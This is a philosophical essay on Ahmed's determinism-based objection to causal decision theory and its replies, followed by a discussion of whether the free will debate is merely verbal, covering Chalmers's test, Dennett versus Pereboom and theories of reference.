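Decision theorists study which option a person ought to choose, given what they believe and want. They divide into two main camps over Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. You can take only an opaque box, or both it and a transparent box that contains $1,000. Yesterday a very reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. You are 99 per cent confident that she predicted correctly.

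Evidential decision theorists rate an option by what you could expect on learning that you had taken it. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, works out the figures:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

So they take one box. Causal decision theorists rate an option by what it would cause. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and either way taking both gets you $1,000 more, so they take both. One option *dominates* another if it is better regardless of the facts you can't influence.

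### Betting on the past

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Arif Ahmed replaces the predictor with determinism. In his example, Suzie is certain that determinism is true and believes she is free to choose. Billy offers her two bets on a proposition, P, and she must take one. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now takes Bet 2.

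| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suzie cannot affect the world 10 million years ago, and Bet 1 leaves her $9 better off than Bet 2 whether P is true or false. If her probability for P is *p*, then on the causal theory Bet 1 is worth 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1 dollars and Bet 2 is worth *p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10 dollars. So a causal decision theorist should advise her to take Bet 1.

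But if Suzie takes Bet 1, the past can't have determined that she would take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, the past determined that she would, so P is true and she wins $1. She knows all this before she chooses. Billy could repeat the offer every day and collect a dollar each time from anyone who followed the causal theory.

The dominant bet, Bet 1, is sure to lose because Suzie's choice and the column vary together, whereas the argument for Bet 1 changes her choice and holds the column fixed. Suppose she takes Bet 2 and wins her dollar. On Lewis's view, she would have won $10 if she had taken Bet 1, because the distant past would have been the same and a tiny miracle would have changed her decision. She could have won that $10 only in a world where something broke our laws. Ahmed concludes that Bet 1 is in effect a bet that the laws of nature will fail, and Suzie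 is certain that they won't.

The problem remains even if determinism is false. Suppose the laws make some proposition Q about the distant past 20 per cent likely if Suzie takes one bet and 80 per cent likely if she takes the other. The first bet wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false. The second wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. The first is $2 better in either case, but Suzie would lose 20 cents on it on average (0.2 × $3 − 0.8 × $1) and gain 20 cents on the second.

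Many thoughtful people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But when Ahmed described Suzie's choice to people "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", they all preferred Bet 2, and the causal decision theorists among them denied that their theory recommends Bet 1.

### How causal decision theorists reply

Wolfgang Schwarz thinks much of the example's appeal comes from how Ahmed presents it. If Billy learns whether P is true by watching which bet Suzie takes, then the payout depends on her act, which she controls, so a causal theorist can recommend Bet 2. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz prefers a version without a bookmaker. Suzie wants a certain ancient state of the world to have obtained, but she also slightly enjoys raising her hand, and that state would have determined her not to raise it. To Schwarz, this looks like Newcomb's problem, and raising her hand looks like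 the better choice.

Schwarz takes another of Ahmed's cases more seriously. You have strong evidence that certain deterministic laws are true, and you want only to speak the truth. Obviously you should affirm the laws rather than deny them. But suppose they are true and you are going to affirm them. On Lewis's view, they would have been false if you had denied them, so a denial would have been true as well. The causal theory therefore gives you no reason to prefer affirming them.

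Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no theory, including a repaired one, can give causal theorists everything they want if it rates an option by supposing that you take it and averaging the value of the possible results. Let D be the deterministic laws and H the proposition that the state of the world in 1900, together with D, entails that you now raise your hand. You affirm D by raising your hand and deny it by keeping your hand down.

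1. To recommend affirming D, the theory must make D more likely, supposing you raise your hand, than not-D is, supposing you don't.
2. If you raise your hand and D is true, then H is true. So supposing you raise it, H is at least as likely as D.
3. If you don't raise your hand, H can be true only if D is false. So supposing you don't raise it, H is at most as likely as not-D.
4. So H is more likely supposing you raise your hand than supposing you don't.

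Suppose that you want H to be true far more than anything else, and slightly prefer to keep your hand down. H is about 1900, so causal decision theorists should recommend keeping it down, just as they recommend taking both boxes. But by line 4, if you care enough about H, the theory recommends raising it. So causal decision theorists have to give up either one of the two verdicts or the usual way of rating options.

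In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz says the trouble arises because things outside your causal control can together entail something inside it. The distant past and the laws are both outside Suzie's control, but together they entail which bet she takes. Van Inwagen's Beta rules out having a choice about something entailed by things nobody has a choice about. A causal theorist who thinks Suzie controls her bet therefore has to deny that a similar rule holds for causal control.

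One response is to give up Lewis's miracles and say that the past would have been slightly different if Suzie had chosen differently. Cian Dorr defends this view, which makes Bet 2 the right choice. But Schwarz asks why the act should get any credit for a past that it does nothing to bring about. Kment adds that Billy could change the proposition to one about whether the actual laws, combined with yesterday's actual state, necessitate Suzie's choice. Bet 1 would then dominate again, because on Dorr's view the laws would be the same whatever she did.

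Gallow's *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* proposes a theory on which the laws and the initial state of the universe would have been the same even if you had acted differently. Since together these entail what you actually did, Gallow has to deny that whatever follows logically from what would have been the case would also have been the case. Hausmann's proof of the repaired Beta relied on that principle.

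In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Timothy Luke Williamson and Alexander Sandgren suggest using impossible worlds, where Suzie can take Bet 1 even though the past and the laws rule it out. They have also proposed ignoring any combination of an act and a past that the laws rule out. This removes the $10 win and the $10 loss from Suzie's table, so Bet 2 is better because it wins $1 while Bet 1 loses $1. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon doubts that a theory of this kind always recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which was the point of having a causal theory.

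Kment combines the two theories. On his account, you should reason evidentially on the assumption that facts beyond your influence determine your act, reason causally on the assumption that they don't, and weight the two results by how likely you think each assumption is. Suzie is certain of determinism, so she should take Bet 2. A drawback is that a convinced determinist should also reason evidentially about Newcomb's boxes, and Kment accepts that the account disagrees with orthodox causal theory about some versions of that problem.

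In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara keeps the causal theory but argues that what "would have happened" depends on which questions matter in the situation. In Newcomb's problem the question is how much money is in the opaque box, and if we hold the answer fixed, you should take both boxes. Suzie's situation raises two questions, whether P is true and whether the laws hold. We can't hold both answers fixed and still let her choose, so McNamara holds neither fixed, and Bet 2 is the better choice. A critic can ask why the predictor's accuracy isn't also a question that matters. McNamara answers that holding it fixed would mean letting the past vary with your choice, which causal theorists don't allow.

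None of these replies is generally accepted. The sure loss doesn't prove the evidential theory right either, because Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024) describes a series of choices in which evidential theorists predictably do worse than causal theorists. But Suzie's case is harder to dismiss than a comparison of average winnings, because she knows exactly what each bet will pay before she chooses.

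### Which words have to change

Much of the vocabulary of choice keeps its usual meaning if determinism is true. Ruth still has reasons and preferences, and she still decided after weighing them. Other expressions need more careful definitions.

| Expression | What it can't mean under determinism | What it can mean |
|---|---|---|
| "I have two options" | The past and the laws leave both open | I don't know which I will take, and I would take whichever I judged best |
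| "I could have chosen the other" | I might have, with the same past and laws | I compared it with the one I chose, and would have taken it for good enough reasons |
| "If I had chosen the other" | Everything before my choice, and every law, would have been the same | Something earlier, or some law, would have been slightly different |
| "That is outside my control" | It follows that everything it entails, even in combination with other such facts, is outside my control too | Nothing I do causes it to be one way or the other |

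Even if the middle column is what people meant all along, as an incompatibilist will say, the right-hand column is enough for making decisions, except in cases like Suzie's. It makes no difference to Ruth whether writing to the bank would have required a tiny miracle on Thursday or a slightly different arrangement of particles a century before her birth. Either way, the bank would have paid a fifth more, and her father would have been three hours away.

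## Is the disagreement only about the words "free will", and should they be dropped?

Two people can agree that Ruth weighed her two offers, that she would have taken the bank's offer if she had judged it better, and that the distant past and the laws of nature settled which one she would judge better. If one of them says she had free will and the other says she didn't, they may disagree only about what "free will" means.

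In *Problems of Ethics* (1930), Moritz Schlick, the philosopher at the centre of the Vienna Circle, called free will a pseudo-problem that Hume had already cleared up. He argued that the laws of a state compel people to do things they don't want to do, whereas the laws of nature only describe what happens. In his view, people who think the laws of nature make them unfree have confused two meanings of "law". Some people probably do make this mistake, but the consequence argument doesn't depend on it. Its premises are that the past and the laws of nature entail what we do and that nobody has a choice about the past or the laws, and neither premise requires the laws to compel anyone.

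### Taking the term away

Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. In a classic example from the philosopher William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. People who disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel have nothing left to argue about once they see that "go round" has two meanings. He does go round the squirrel if the phrase means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it.

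Most disputes are harder to diagnose, so Chalmers proposes a test:

1. Forbid the disputed expression.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the parties still disagree about, and that was part of the original dispute.
3. If there is one, the dispute wasn't wholly verbal, and they can argue about that sentence instead. If there is none, it probably was verbal.

If two people disagree about whether Owen is a thief and we forbid the word "thief", they may still disagree about whether he took the money. People who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may find that they agree about its size, its orbit and everything else once they stop using the word "planet".

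The test has an exception. If a language had only one moral word, "good", forbidding it would leave people unable to state real moral disagreements. Chalmers thinks this happens in English only with especially basic concepts, which he calls bedrock. He doesn't expect the test to give a single result for free will, because the result depends on who is arguing.

Pereboom, a sceptic about free will, accepts in *Response to Daniel Dennett on Free Will Skepticism* (2017) that people could shape and control their actions even if determinism were true, and he keeps forward-looking blame. He remarks that if compatibilism required no more than this, virtually everyone in the debate would be a compatibilist. Dennett, a compatibilist, replies in *Response to De Caro, Lavazza, Lemos, and Pereboom* (2017) that this would be a success, because it would mean he had described a kind of free will that nobody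 wants to give up.

Without the words "free will", Dennett and Pereboom still disagree about "deserve". Dennett thinks Owen deserves a penalty because he knowingly broke rules he had tacitly agreed to live by. Pereboom replies that if its good effects justify the penalty, it is an incentive and Owen doesn't deserve it. If we drop "deserve" as well, we can still compare what each would do with Owen. Pereboom would allow fines and short prison terms as deterrents. He would detain dangerous offenders only as we quarantine people with infectious diseases, doing them no more harm than protecting others requires and accepting a duty to rehabilitate them. Dennett agrees that punishment needs major reform, but denies that determinism is a reason for it. Their dispute is therefore largely but not wholly verbal, since they disagree about why the reform is needed.

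P. F. Strawson and his son Galen disagree about more than words. P. F. Strawson held that determinism gives us no reason to stop holding people responsible, and Galen holds that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything. Chalmers suggests applying the test again to "moral responsibility", in case they mean different things by it. They do in part, because Galen Strawson's kind requires people to have made their own characters, and his father never claimed that anyone had done that. But they would still disagree about whether Ruth's resentment of Owen is justified, given that he didn't create the greed that moved him, and that question uses neither "free will" nor "responsible". For P. F. Strawson it is enough that Owen acted with ill will or indifference. Galen Strawson's argument implies that any resentment that treats Owen as ultimately to blame rests on a mistake.

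Lewis and van Inwagen disagree about whether Ruth was able to write to the bank if determinism is true. If we also drop the word "able", it is hard to find anything else they disagree about. Both can accept that the past and the laws entailed her email to the hospital, that she would have written to the bank if she had chosen to, and that nobody can break a law of nature. In *A dialogue on Free Will*, Balaguer concludes that the consequence argument succeeds if "has a choice about" means what incompatibilists say it means, but has a false premise if it means what compatibilists say.

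Chalmers is more cautious, because the concept of what a person could have done may be bedrock for van Inwagen. If it is, he and Lewis still disagree but have no other words for stating their disagreement, and the test can't distinguish this from a verbal dispute. But van Inwagen also connects ability with fault. His arguments imply that nothing would be anyone's fault if determinism were true, and Lewis had no reason to accept that.

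### The problem without the words

In his lecture in Jansen and Näger, van Inwagen states the problem without using "free", "will" or "responsible". To explain why, he imagines three philosophers quarrelling about what realism "really" is. One says it is the view that truth doesn't depend on minds or cultures, another that universals exist, and the third that there is a material world independent of perception. The quarrel is pointless because "realism" is a technical term, and each may define it as they like. He thinks the same of quarrels about what free will really is.

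He starts from four theses, here with labels added:

- **Ability:** at least sometimes, when a person is trying to decide between incompatible courses of action, she is able to take each of them.
- **Fault:** if anyone has ever been to blame for the harm that their own decision led to, the ability thesis is true.
- **Determinism:** the past and the laws of nature determine a unique future.
- **Indeterminism:** they don't.

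The consequence argument seems to prove that the ability thesis is false if determinism is true. The *Mind* argument, that an undetermined choice is only luck, seems to prove that it is also false if determinism is false. If the ability thesis is false either way and the fault thesis is true, nothing has ever been anybody's fault. But it seems obvious that many bad things, such as the patients' loss of their money, have been somebody's fault. Something in this reasoning must be wrong, and the main positions on free will differ about what it is.

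| What is wrong | Who thinks so |
|---|---|
| The consequence argument | Lewis and other compatibilists about ability |
| The *Mind* argument | Libertarians |
| The arguments for the fault thesis | Frankfurt and Fischer |
| The belief that some things are people's fault | Galen Strawson, and Pereboom if "fault" implies desert |

Van Inwagen calls this the Culpability Problem and says he has given up on it because it is too hard. His restatement is the best evidence that the debate isn't merely verbal, since people can disagree about all four rows without using the words "free will". He complains that many books on free will commit "verbal essentialism", meaning that nothing would be left of them if their authors couldn't use those words. A compatibilist who only redefines "free will" hasn't answered any of the arguments.

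The restatement still relies on "able" and "fault". Van Inwagen fixes the meaning of "able" by asking what a person is in a position to promise, but a compatibilist may doubt that determinism would remove ability in this sense. So there is still a dispute about meaning, but it is now about the ordinary word "able".

### Does it matter which kind is the real one?

Balaguer, in *The Metaphysical Irrelevance of the Compatibilism Debate*, argues that we can find out everything about human decisions without knowing what free will is. We can define as many kinds of freedom as we like and ask which of them people have:

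- **Hume-freedom** is doing what you want.
- **Frankfurt-freedom** is having the will you want.
- **Libertarian freedom** is making some decisions that nothing determines but that aren't random, where the lack of determining causes contributes to your control over them.

Determinism obviously allows Hume-freedom and Frankfurt-freedom and rules out libertarian freedom. So Balaguer thinks the debate over whether free will is compatible with determinism is about which of these kinds the term "free will" refers to.

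He compares them to two linguists, Carstairs and Caruthers, who disagree about the meaning of "planet". Astronomers have found an object called Wilma beyond Pluto. It counts as a planet on Carstairs's theory but not on Caruthers's, so their dispute affects whether the sentence "There is a tenth planet" is true. But if the astronomers already know Wilma's size, composition and orbit, neither linguist can teach them anything more about the solar system. In the same way, someone who knew which kinds of freedom Ruth has would learn nothing more about her from being told which kind is free will.

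People obviously have Hume-freedom, so for Balaguer the main open question is whether they have libertarian freedom. He thinks this depends on what he calls torn decisions, such as when someone finds her reasons for chocolate and vanilla ice cream equally strong and just chooses one. Balaguer argues that her decision was free in the libertarian sense if each flavour really had about an even chance at that moment and nothing else influenced which one she chose. He thinks there is no good evidence yet about whether brains work like this.

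His argument is convincing about how decisions work, but less so about moral responsibility. He supposes we know that people are responsible in a sense that requires only Hume-freedom, and are not responsible in a sense that requires libertarian freedom. He says that asking which of these is *real* responsibility, or which is fair, is then just another question about a word. But a judge who knew all this would still have to decide whether to send Owen to prison, and agreeing on definitions wouldn't settle that. Chalmers's exception may apply here, because people can still disagree about what to do when they have no moral words left to express the disagreement.

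### "That isn't what people mean"

Critics of compatibilism often complain that compatibilists have kept the term "free will" by changing its meaning. In *Sam Harris vs. Dan Dennett on free will* (Why Evolution Is True, 2014), Coyne called Dennett's solution largely semantic. Harris, in *Free will and free will*, says that Dennett "bypasses the traditional idea" and offers a revised one. Harris thinks the urge for vengeance depends on the traditional idea, so he wants to show that the idea is false.

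Dennett replies in *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"* (2017) that we often keep a word after finding out that most people were wrong about the thing it names. People once thought the sun was a bright object that goes round the earth, but when they learned better, nobody concluded that there was no sun. Most people also have confused ideas about colour. Atoms have no colour, yet a shop that sells red paint isn't committing fraud. Psychologists still use "memory" and "belief", though the ordinary idea of the mind is full of mistakes. Dennett agrees that the popular notion of free will is "a mess", and sees compatibilists as repairing it. In *Natural Freedom*, he grants that philosophers can define kinds of free will that determinism would rule out, but denies that those kinds matter.

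Van Inwagen answers with a parody. Someone searching for the fountain of youth is told that it exists and is a regimen of diet and exercise that can prolong youthful vigour by fifteen years. The regimen may be worth following, but it isn't what the person was looking for. Van Inwagen also doubts that colour is a good parallel, because "colour" has an ordinary meaning to correct, while he thinks "free will" on its own has no ordinary meaning.

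Whether a revised concept can keep its old name depends on how many of the old concept's uses it still has. The sun still warms us and marks the days, even though we now know that the earth goes round it. Dennett's concept of free will still distinguishes people who act on their own judgement from people acting under threat, and it still supports holding people to their promises. But it can't justify the claim that Owen deserves to suffer even if no good comes of it. For people who wanted free will to justify that claim, as for Harris's imagined avenger, Dennett's version is more like the diet. For everyone else, his comparison with the sun works.

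Dennett himself considered giving up the term. *Is Dennett rethinking free will?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2014) quotes a long passage from his interview in Bonicalzi and De Caro's *Free Will. Thirty Points of View* (2013), where he says that the everyday concept has two criteria that are close to inconsistent. Free will is supposed to be morally important, and a choice determined by earlier causes is supposed not to be free. Dennett had always given priority to moral importance.

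At a workshop he organised, Carroll then met scientists who gave priority to the other criterion. They cheerfully denied that they had free will and thought this had no implications for morality. They advised him to leave the term to the libertarians and ask whether science threatens "moral competence". He wrote that he was "beginning to appreciate the benefits of discarding the term", but added that avoiding misunderstandings without it would also take a lot of work.

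Dennett still thought that people can deserve praise and blame, and he didn't give up the term. He was defending a free will "worth wanting" in 2017, and he was still defining it when Cashin-Garbutt interviewed him for *Tackling the hard questions of neuroscience* (2019). Coyne, who had been at the workshop, claimed to have proposed dropping the term first. In *A philosopher tries to rescue free will* (Why Evolution Is True, 2017), he also wrote that he doesn't care whether anyone redefines the term, and that he cares about how determinism should change society, above all the courts.

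### What ties a word to a thing

If people have badly mistaken beliefs about free will, some philosophers would conclude that it doesn't exist, and others that it exists but isn't what people thought. Choosing between these conclusions requires a theory of reference, which explains what makes a word stand for one thing and not another.

On a *descriptive* theory, a word stands for whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. Nobody has the magical powers people associated with "witch", so there are no witches. On a *sample* theory, a word stands for the kind of thing speakers were pointing to when they introduced it, even if they described it wrongly, so sailors who thought whales were fish were still talking about whales.

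In 1955, the British philosopher Antony Flew made the paradigm-case argument, which relies on an early relative of the sample theory. Turner (2013) explains in *(Metasemantically) Securing Free Will* that Flew thought we learn a word like "free" from examples, and that the word applies to whatever is relevantly like them. Suppose we teach a child the word by pointing to Colin, who sold his café because he wanted to retire. Then Colin's act is free, because it is like itself. If we later discover that determinism is true, we learn something surprising about Colin's act, but it is still free.

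Van Inwagen objected with a case in which Martians put a device in everyone's brain at birth and have controlled every human thought and action since. By Flew's reasoning, the acts we used as examples of free action would still be free, but anyone who discovered the Martians would surely conclude that nobody had ever acted freely.

Most philosophers have taken this objection to be decisive, but Turner thinks a better theory of meaning can answer it. He imagines an ideal interpreter who knows everything about how a community uses its words and gives them the meanings that make the most sense of the speakers. She tries to make their confident everyday judgements true and to respect their general beliefs about the things the words refer to.

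The word "solid" shows how these aims can conflict. Most people would say a solid object has no empty space in it, yet physicists tell us tables are largely empty space. The interpreter still counts tables as solid, because they hold their shape and resist pressure much as people expected. But if every table were a thin shell around a vacuum, and a demon sealed each cut as we sawed into it, she would decide that tables weren't solid.

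Turner thinks Martian control is like the demon's shells, and determinism is like the empty space in ordinary tables. People developed the idea of acting freely to deal with threats, manipulation and compulsion, and their use of it has never depended on what particles are doing. So even if determinism contradicts some ordinary belief about freedom, the interpreter could give up that belief and still call Colin free.

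This is a weaker claim than compatibilism. If determinism is false, the interpreter may give "free" a meaning that excludes determined acts, so the word's meaning could depend on physics that no speaker knows. The argument would also fail if people would stop calling acts free on learning that determinism is true. Turner cites surveys in which about two-thirds of participants called a determined act free. But most of Nichols and Knobe's students denied that anyone in a deterministic universe could be fully responsible, so the evidence doesn't yet show what people would do.

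### Drop it, keep it, revise it or let it vary

Caruso (2015), in *Free will eliminativism*, wants to drop the concept of free will. He argues that "free will" differs from other terms from false theories because our experience of acting helps to fix what it refers to. If that experience presents us as having a power that determinism rules out, and we have no such power, then the term refers to nothing. *Preserving preservationism (about free will)* notes that this conclusion follows easily on a descriptive theory of reference, and that Caruso claims it on a sample theory too. The weak point is the claim that our experience presents us as having such a power, since Ruth's sense that both jobs were open to her may have been only her not yet knowing which she would take.

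Manuel Vargas thinks that free will exists but that people have false beliefs about it. He thinks we should correct those beliefs and keep the practice of holding people responsible. Pereboom considers this view close to Dennett's and has the same worry about both, that a response to someone's action is only an incentive if it is justified by its good effects.

Shaun Nichols thinks that reference is ambiguous, and that some contexts call for a descriptive reading and others for a looser one. A sceptic who denies that there is free will and a compatibilist who affirms it could then both be saying something true. McCormick (2017), in *Why we should(n't) be discretionists about free will*, doubts that Nichols can both hold this view and use it to dissolve the apparent disagreement. In *A Discretionary Case for Preservationism about Free Will*, McCormick argues for keeping the term, because the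 choice between ways of fixing reference depends on what we care about, and victims' concerns should have priority.

These policies would affect how we describe Marta, who signed away her café because the buyer threatened to burn it down.

| Policy | Is it true that "Marta didn't sign of her own free will"? | What we lose |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the term | We don't say it. We say that the buyer threatened her. | A short phrase that covers threats, hypnosis and sleepwalking |
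| Keep it | Yes | A clear break with the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer |
| Revise it | Yes, once we have corrected what people think it implies | Easy communication, until people learn the correction |
| Let context decide | Yes in court, though a sceptic in a seminar may say that nobody has free will | A simple way to tell whether two people disagree |

Contract law would lose little under any proposal to drop the term "free will", since the modern rule on duress already does without it. Criminal law could lose more. A judge who says that an offender chose crime of his own free will may mean only that nobody forced him, or may be giving a reason why he deserves to suffer. Without the term, the judge would have to say which. Chalmers points out that disputes about words such as "torture" can matter a great deal even when they are verbal, because the word people use affects their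 attitudes.

Ordinary speakers could also misunderstand the sceptics. *What Should We Tell People About Free Will?* describes a cautionary tale of Dennett's, in which a neurosurgeon jokingly tells a patient that her team now controls his behaviour. He believes her, acts irresponsibly and ends up in trouble with the law. Dennett concludes that scientists should stop telling people they have no free will. But the patient's mistake was to think he had lost ordinary control over his actions, which determinism doesn't take away. A scientist could tell him that he couldn't have acted differently given exactly the same past and laws of nature, but that he could still stop and think before acting. That scientist would be a sceptic about one kind of free will without giving him an excuse for acting irresponsibly.
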